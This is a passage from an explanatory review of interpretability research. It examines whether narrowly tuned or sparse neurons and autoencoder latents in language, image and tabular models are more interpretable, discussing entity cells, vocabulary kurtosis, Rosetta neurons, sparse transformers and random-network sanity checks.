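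In the activation test, the team tried nine strengths for each entity, from the neuron's normal value to 200 times its normal distance from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this could make the results too optimistic. As a rough estimate, if the right neuron were no better than the controls and each of the nine attempts had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time. That is much higher than 1.8% but far below 63.3%, so the choice of strength probably doesn't explain the main result. Reporting only the best strength does, however, make the neurons look more dependable than they would be at a fixed strength.

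The team's method of selecting neurons may also have added noise. They report using two prompts per entity for localization, although an appendix lists 100 templates. With only two prompts, a neuron can score highly because its two z values happen to be nearly identical. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, whereas one with values of 18 and 20 scores 361. Such coincidences can't account for most of the list, though, because for 190 of the 200 entities, the same neuron also ranked first in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions. Values that nearly matched by chance would rarely still do so after that training.

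The results were weaker in other model families. The table shows how many neurons passed the suppression test and how many of the corresponding entities also passed a version of the activation test. In this version, activating up to five neurons had to restore at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperform both controls.

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also passed activation | Share of all 200 entities |
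|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neuron stayed the same only 30–50% of the time when the form of a name changed. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also affected the control entity. The best answer to the objection about names is therefore weaker in these models. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. They say that entity cells are reproducible but depend on the model, and that even in Qwen2.5-7B not every entity has a reliable one.

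### A search through hospital records

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) compared each neuron's responses across a list of concepts. The neurons were in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model used emergency department records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care, and the concepts were groups of diagnostic codes, such as transport accidents.

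For every neuron and concept, they calculated how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has that code. They then asked how unusual this was among the model's 2,304 neurons:

surprisal = −ln(share of neurons that reveal at least as much about the concept)

selectivity = surprisal for one concept / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts

A neuron's selectivity approaches 1 if it is unusually informative about one concept and no others. The highest value found was 0.73. The neuron and concept with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity gave a statistically significant result in two of the four prediction tasks. One of these was a neuron for congenital malformations in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care. Four other neurons were at least as informative about congenital malformations, as measured by surprisal. Another neuron was more informative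 about transport accidents than any other in the model, but its selectivity was only 0.30.

Knauer and Rodner conclude that some neurons are moderately selective, but report finding no grandmother cells. They also note that the selectivity score tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter. For example, a neuron with a surprisal of 6 for one concept and 1 for every other has a selectivity of 6/8, or 0.75, when the list has three concepts. The same neuron has a selectivity of 6/25, or 0.24, when the list has 20.

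Even a score close to 1 would not show that a neuron responds to only one concept. Surprisal depends on how a neuron ranks among the others. If every neuron responded strongly to heart disease, one that responded slightly less than the rest would have a surprisal near zero for that concept. The neuron would look selective for something else while still responding to heart disease. The statistical tests also assume that scores are independent across neurons and concepts, which is unlikely in a network whose neurons share inputs.

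### What a unit has to show

Bowers's definition of a grandmother cell gives a workable standard. The unit's activation must pass some threshold for one item in its various forms, and for nothing else. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes this as a clear separation between the unit's activations for one class and its activations for all others.

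As in the debate about the brain, weaker responses to similar things don't rule out a unit as a grandmother cell. Bowers cites a study of a localist reading model with about 30,000 words, in which a typical word unit responded above its resting level to about 50 words.

Whether the network also has to use the unit is less clear. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* accepts that grandmother cells may exist but doubts that they do anything. It compares them to a light on a food-serving machine that turns red when the machine is about to serve pie and green when it is about to serve salad. The light is a perfect "pie detector", but the machine would serve the same food without it. A unit like that could still be a grandmother cell by Bowers's definition, and it would be useful to someone who wanted to know what the network was representing, but it wouldn't explain how the network works.

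| Unit | Responds to its item in different forms | Nothing else activates it as strongly | Network uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter units in Bowers and colleagues' network | Yes, in every word with the letter | Yes, across all 1,000 words | Varies from no effect to complete failure |
| AlexNet butterfly unit | Mostly, but often weakly | No | Not tested |
| Cat neuron | Partly | No | Not tested |
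| Trump neuron in CLIP | Yes, in pictures and text | Mostly, at its strongest activations | Unclear |
| Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, in the few examples tested | Not tested directly, and three pairs of entities share a neuron | Yes for many, under strong interventions |
| Most selective TabPFN neuron | Not tested | Not tested directly | Not tested |

The letter units come closest to meeting the whole standard, but they represent letters in an artificial vocabulary rather than individual people. The entity cells have the best causal evidence of any unit in a large network, but they have not been tested for exclusivity, the defining property of a grandmother cell. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by passing a few billion tokens of ordinary text through Qwen2.5-7B, recording everything that activates the Obama neuron as strongly as mentions of Barack Obama do, and checking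 how the neuron responds to Michelle Obama and to the Japanese city of Obama.

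## How well does narrow tuning predict interpretability across many units?

Even a thorough test of the Obama neuron would cover only one of several hundred thousand neurons. To estimate how well narrow tuning predicts interpretability, researchers need to measure both narrowness and interpretability in many units, and the measure of interpretability must not just be another measure of narrowness.

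### Vocabulary kurtosis as a guide

Some of the best evidence that narrow tuning predicts interpretability comes from Avrahamy and colleagues, who compared concept neurons with random ones. The median concept neuron had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. The project that identified the concept neurons also found that ablating them made the models worse at writing about the corresponding concepts, so the neurons seem interpretable on the stricter reading too.

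Models also seem to learn high vocabulary kurtosis. In a newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median neuron's kurtosis was roughly that of a bell curve at the start of training, then rose sharply early on, mostly in the middle and final layers.

The statistic is also the basis of ROTATE, the method with which Avrahamy and colleagues split neurons into components. ROTATE starts from a neuron's list of weights w and searches for a similar list v that acts on fewer tokens. It minimises

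loss = −λ log(1 + excess kurtosis of v's vocabulary projection) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

The first term rewards concentration on a few tokens, the second penalises v for pointing away from w, and λ balances the two. After finding one such list of tokens, called a vocabulary channel, the method hides the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again. One neuron in Gemma 2 2B had a channel for "until" and another for "negative".

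Since every channel has high kurtosis by design, the channels show how often high kurtosis comes with a usable description. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed the team's test with newly written texts, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed. The descriptions also drew on texts that activate the neuron, so high kurtosis isn't the only reason channels passed.

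In a check on 20 neurons, the channels' top 50 tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the original neurons' vocabulary projections, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for random tokens. Of these tokens, 2.9% were in the original neuron's top 200, about 37 times as many as expected by chance. But an optimiser can evidently find concentrated sets of tokens that the neuron itself barely promotes. A channel's high kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents the channel's concept, and the test with new texts matters more.

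### Neurons that recur in different models

Dravid and colleagues studied neurons that several models share, which they call Rosetta Neurons. They ran two language models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. A pair counted as Rosetta Neurons if each was the other's best match. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches, and scrambling the order of one model's activations left only 20 to 100 matches.

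The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons, and their share falls by at least half. In the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, the average vocabulary kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rose with network size, while the average for other neurons stayed close to that of a bell curve. The team concludes that as networks grow, their neurons split into a shared group that becomes cleaner and a larger group that stays mixed.

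They explain this with a model of how a network might share out its neurons. Features are ranked by importance, which falls with rank r as r to the power −β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance everything else contributes. With N neurons, the network chooses the scores to

maximise Σ (importance of r) × log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r at most κN

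where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very mixed neuron helps more than polishing a clean one. The solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

with r₀ growing roughly as N to the power 1/β. Suppose β is 2 and r₀ is 1,000. The 500th feature then has a score of 3, so it accounts for 75% of its neuron's variance, and the 1,500th has no neuron to speak of. With four times as many neurons, r₀ roughly doubles. The 500th feature now accounts for 94% of its neuron's variance and the 1,500th for 44%. The number of clean neurons has only doubled, so they are a smaller share of the total.

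In this model, a feature's importance depends partly on how often it occurs, so other things being equal, a rarer feature is less likely to get a clean neuron. The model therefore gives no reason to expect the most rarely active neurons in a network to be the cleanest. It does predict that rarer features will get clean neurons as networks grow. In larger Pythia models, the texts that most activate Rosetta Neurons did shift towards code and mathematics. The DINOv3 family of image models showed no clear growth pattern, which the team attributes to the models' unusual training.

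In language models, the team measured narrowness by vocabulary kurtosis and, citing Avrahamy and colleagues, also treated kurtosis as a sign of monosemanticity. Because the same number measures both, this half of the study can't test whether one predicts the other.

The image half has a separate measure of monosemanticity, GPT-5.4's judgement of each neuron's top pictures. By that measure, Rosetta Neurons became more monosemantic as models grew, while other neurons became less so. To check these judgements, the team asked GPT-5.4 to separate five further pictures that activate a neuron from five that barely do. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The image half links monosemanticity to recurring across models without measuring how narrowly neurons are tuned, and a broadly tuned neuron, such as one for texture, could recur too.

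The JavaScript neuron picked out JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98. Dravid and colleagues trained the largest version of GPT-2 on the functions the neuron selected, and the model's perplexity on new JavaScript (lower is better) fell from 6.73 to 3.02. It fell to 3.01 after training on the real JavaScript portion of the data and to 3.59 after training on random functions. The neuron was the most strongly active of the Rosetta Neurons that a language model had linked to JavaScript, so these results show how well such a neuron can perform but don't establish what is typical.

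### Making neurons sparse by force

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing how sparse the neurons are and measuring how their interpretability changes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer language models on simple children's stories. Each layer of their main model had 8,192 neurons, but at every token the model set all except the eight most active to zero, so the average neuron was active on about 0.1% of tokens.

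The test covered 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated it. Ten did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Most that can be active at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.667 |
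| Dense, same language-modelling loss | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 256 | 0.565 |

The sparse model scored well above the dense model of the same width, so extra neurons alone don't explain the result. The paper reports a 43% improvement over the dense model with the same loss. The improvement looks larger when measured from the score for guessing, which the sparse model beat by 0.366 and the dense model by 0.105. The sparse model used eight times as many neurons per layer to reach the same loss.

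The neurons also had clear roles in the model's predictions. Given a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something, the full model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat" coming next. When all but 11 neurons were set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability. These 11 included neurons for hunger and for named characters. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12.

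Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, and measured which sparse neurons tended to be active with each dense neuron. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the co-activation. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon", among other things. The number 150 depends on how much the team compressed the layer. There were eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, and each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones, which works out to about 160 sparse neurons per dense neuron.

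Sparse neurons that are often active together overlapped more in the dense layer than those that rarely are. This seems to contradict the toy models, in which features overlap more easily if they rarely occur together. But the overlap may be partly an artefact, because the measurements for two neurons that are often active together used some of the same text.

The experiment is strong evidence that training a small model to be sparse makes its neurons easier to describe. It is weaker evidence that the sparsest neurons in an already trained model are easier to describe than the others, because the limit of eight changes what every neuron learns. The stories are also simple, and the team says a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

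An earlier method encouraged sparsity without enforcing it. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues changed the function σ so that a layer's largest values stayed large and the others shrank. For example, values of 4, 4, 1 and 1 would become about 1.9, 1.9, 0.02 and 0.02. More neurons looked interpretable, but the researchers warned that other features might be hidden in the small activations, which people rarely examine. The sparse model prevents this because every neuron outside the top eight outputs exactly zero. A hard limit also carries a risk if it is too low, since sparse autoencoders with too few active latents learn mixtures of features.

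### What else is in the top tenth?

The earlier calculation with likelihood ratios showed that high kurtosis can't establish much about a single neuron if interpretable neurons are rare. It can still help researchers search for interpretable neurons.

Suppose 2% of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, or 200, are concept neurons. If half of them are in the top tenth for kurtosis, as in Llama-2-7B, then 100 of the 1,000 neurons in the top tenth would be concept neurons. The other 100 concept neurons would be scattered among the 9,000 neurons with lower kurtosis.

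Someone checking neurons at random would have to look at about 50 to find one concept neuron, compared with ten if they checked only the top tenth. The other 900 neurons may also be meaningful. For example, a neuron that promotes closing brackets is easy to describe, but it might not have counted as a concept neuron.

Some of the 900 neurons could have high kurtosis for reasons unrelated to meaning. Vocabulary kurtosis, like the kurtosis of activations, can't distinguish a mixture of features from a single feature, so a neuron that promotes "lipstick", "boar" and "zip" can score as highly as one that promotes "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday". Telling them apart requires a measure of coherence, such as a rating of whether the top tokens belong together or, for image models, the average similarity of the top images.

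"Glitch" tokens are another cause. The model rarely saw these tokens in training, and some have very long vectors, so their scores can be extreme whatever the neuron does. If the scores of a 256,000-token vocabulary follow a bell curve, their kurtosis is 3, and moving a single token to 50 standard deviations from the mean raises it to about 27. Avrahamy and colleagues found that their search often ended up at such tokens, so they had to exclude the known ones. Dravid and colleagues' version of the measure is less affected by this problem because it ignores the length of each token's vector.

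Searching for high kurtosis can also fail when kurtosis is measured over the wrong set of numbers. As a comparison for ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues applied FastICA, an older method that also searches for components with high kurtosis, to the vectors of the tokens most and least similar to a neuron's weights. Its descriptions passed the test with new texts only 25% of the time, about the same as the random baseline. FastICA measures kurtosis over a different set of numbers than ROTATE does, so this result doesn't count against vocabulary kurtosis in particular.

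Low kurtosis isn't a reliable sign of a meaningless neuron either, since the token frequency neurons have low kurtosis but are meaningful. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also leaves out components that work outside the vocabulary, such as those that track position or regulate confidence.

### Are rarely active units easier to score?

The automated interpretability score comes from a separate procedure, so it avoids the circularity of using kurtosis to measure both narrow tuning and interpretability. But the score may be higher for rarely active units for reasons unrelated to the quality of their descriptions.

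When half of the test examples activate the unit and half don't, the expected score is

score = ½ × (share of active examples that fit the description + share of silent examples that don't)

Two units with equally flawed descriptions can get different scores. Suppose each description fits 90% of the inputs that activate its unit, but only 45% of the inputs it fits activate the unit. The first unit is active on 30% of inputs. Its description fits 60% of all inputs, including about 47% of those that don't activate the unit, so it scores about 0.71. The second unit is active on 0.1% of inputs. Its description fits 0.2% of all inputs, including only about 0.1% of those that don't activate the unit, so it scores 0.95.

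The second description could be much worse and still score well. If it fitted 1% of all inputs, only 9% of those inputs would activate the unit, but the score would still be about 0.945, because the ten silent examples would almost never include an input that fits the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found the same weakness in other tests of rare concepts.

The difference of 0.24 between these two units is larger than the 0.20 between the sparse model and the dense one of the same width, so in principle the sparse model's neurons could have scored higher without having better descriptions. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the team also checked the examples for 20 random sparse neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. A fairer comparison would count a dense neuron as active only on its strongest 0.1% of tokens, so that both tests were equally easy.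 It would also help to use silent examples that resemble the active ones, such as texts about sadness for a neuron described as responding to hunger.

### Sparse latents from networks that have learned nothing

A more radical check is to score units from an untrained network. To do this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word looked different each time.

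For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents and then judged whether tokens marked as active were marked correctly. In the larger models, latents from random networks often scored about as well as latents from trained ones, but in the smallest models they scored noticeably worse. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

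The control shows that sparse activity doesn't guarantee a good score. Every autoencoder allowed 32 active latents per token, and all the autoencoders for a given model had the same number of latents, so the average latent was equally sparse in the trained, random and control versions. Yet the control scored close to chance. To score well, a latent also has to respond to something that recurs in the text, although in a random network this can be something very simple.

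Heap and colleagues measured how simple by looking at how each latent's activity was distributed over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if latents came to represent things that many different words can express. In random networks it tended to stay low, so many latents responded to only one token or a few.

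It isn't surprising that a random network allows this, because each token always enters it as the same list of numbers, and the random layers turn different tokens' lists into new lists that still differ. The autoencoder then only has to find them. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even strengthen sparse patterns in their input. Their toy experiments gave some support to both ideas but didn't settle which matters more.

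In one respect, narrow tuning did predict interpretability in these random networks. A latent that responds only to "the" is very narrow, and the description "the word 'the'" correctly predicts its activity. But that description doesn't show that the network learned something or uses the latent. On the stricter reading of interpretability, which requires knowing what a unit's activity does, there is little to describe in a random network. Anyone who judged autoencoders by how few tokens their latents respond to would tend to prefer the untrained networks.

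Heap and colleagues also noticed that scores rose with model size in every version except the control. They speculate that larger autoencoders have more specific latents, which makes the classification easier. The arithmetic above supports this explanation, but a more specific latent may also have a better description, and we can't tell from the average scores which of these effects raised them.

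### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which has the same first author as *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made parts of the autoencoder random without changing the language model. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder determines what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

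In one version of the autoencoder, the decoder's directions started out random and had to stay close to where they started. Its latents had an average interpretability score of 0.88, almost the same as the 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Another version had random, fixed encoder directions, and training changed just the activation thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

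The first result is less damaging than it looks. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder in this version was trained without restriction. The decoder could also change somewhat. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to the starting one. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent could move a long way towards a real feature within this limit.

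The random encoder is the better test of narrow tuning. All the autoencoders in the comparison had about 160 active latents per token, so the average latent was active on about 0.2% of tokens whether its encoder was trained or random. Their interpretability still differed greatly, which is good evidence that how rarely a unit is active doesn't determine whether we can describe it. Random directions also produced a fair number of plausible latents, including one for words that express kindness, so a researcher who showed only the best examples could make a random encoder look impressive.

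Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average. They gave the autoencoders the same number of latents and the same average number active. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. So matching the average sparsity of the data did not ensure that the autoencoders found the right features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

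### Comparing units within one network

Most of these studies compare whole groups, either sparse models with dense ones or trained autoencoders with random ones. A researcher studying one network wants to know whether its more narrowly tuned units are the more interpretable ones, which is a slightly different question.

Among the autoencoder latents discussed earlier, activation frequency had almost no correlation with how well the descriptions of radiology latents worked or with how reliably Tian and colleagues' latents responded to similar texts.

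These results don't rule out a relationship over a wider range of activation frequencies. Training has already made nearly all latents sparse, so the correlations mostly compare latents that activate rarely with ones that activate even more rarely. Similarly, height might be a poor predictor of basketball success among professional players but a good one in the general population. Ordinary neurons vary more in how often they activate, but a study of them would need a scoring task that doesn't favour the rarely active ones.

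The monkey neurons that Lad and colleagues described in words allow a rough comparison with a brain. At least 95% of the V4 neurons that weren't sparse passed the test, so being sparse could have raised the chance of passing by at most five percentage points. But we can't learn much about which neurons are easier to interpret from a test that nearly all of them passed, sparse or not. A harder test, in which the description also had to predict weak responses and silence, might have shown clearer differences between neurons.
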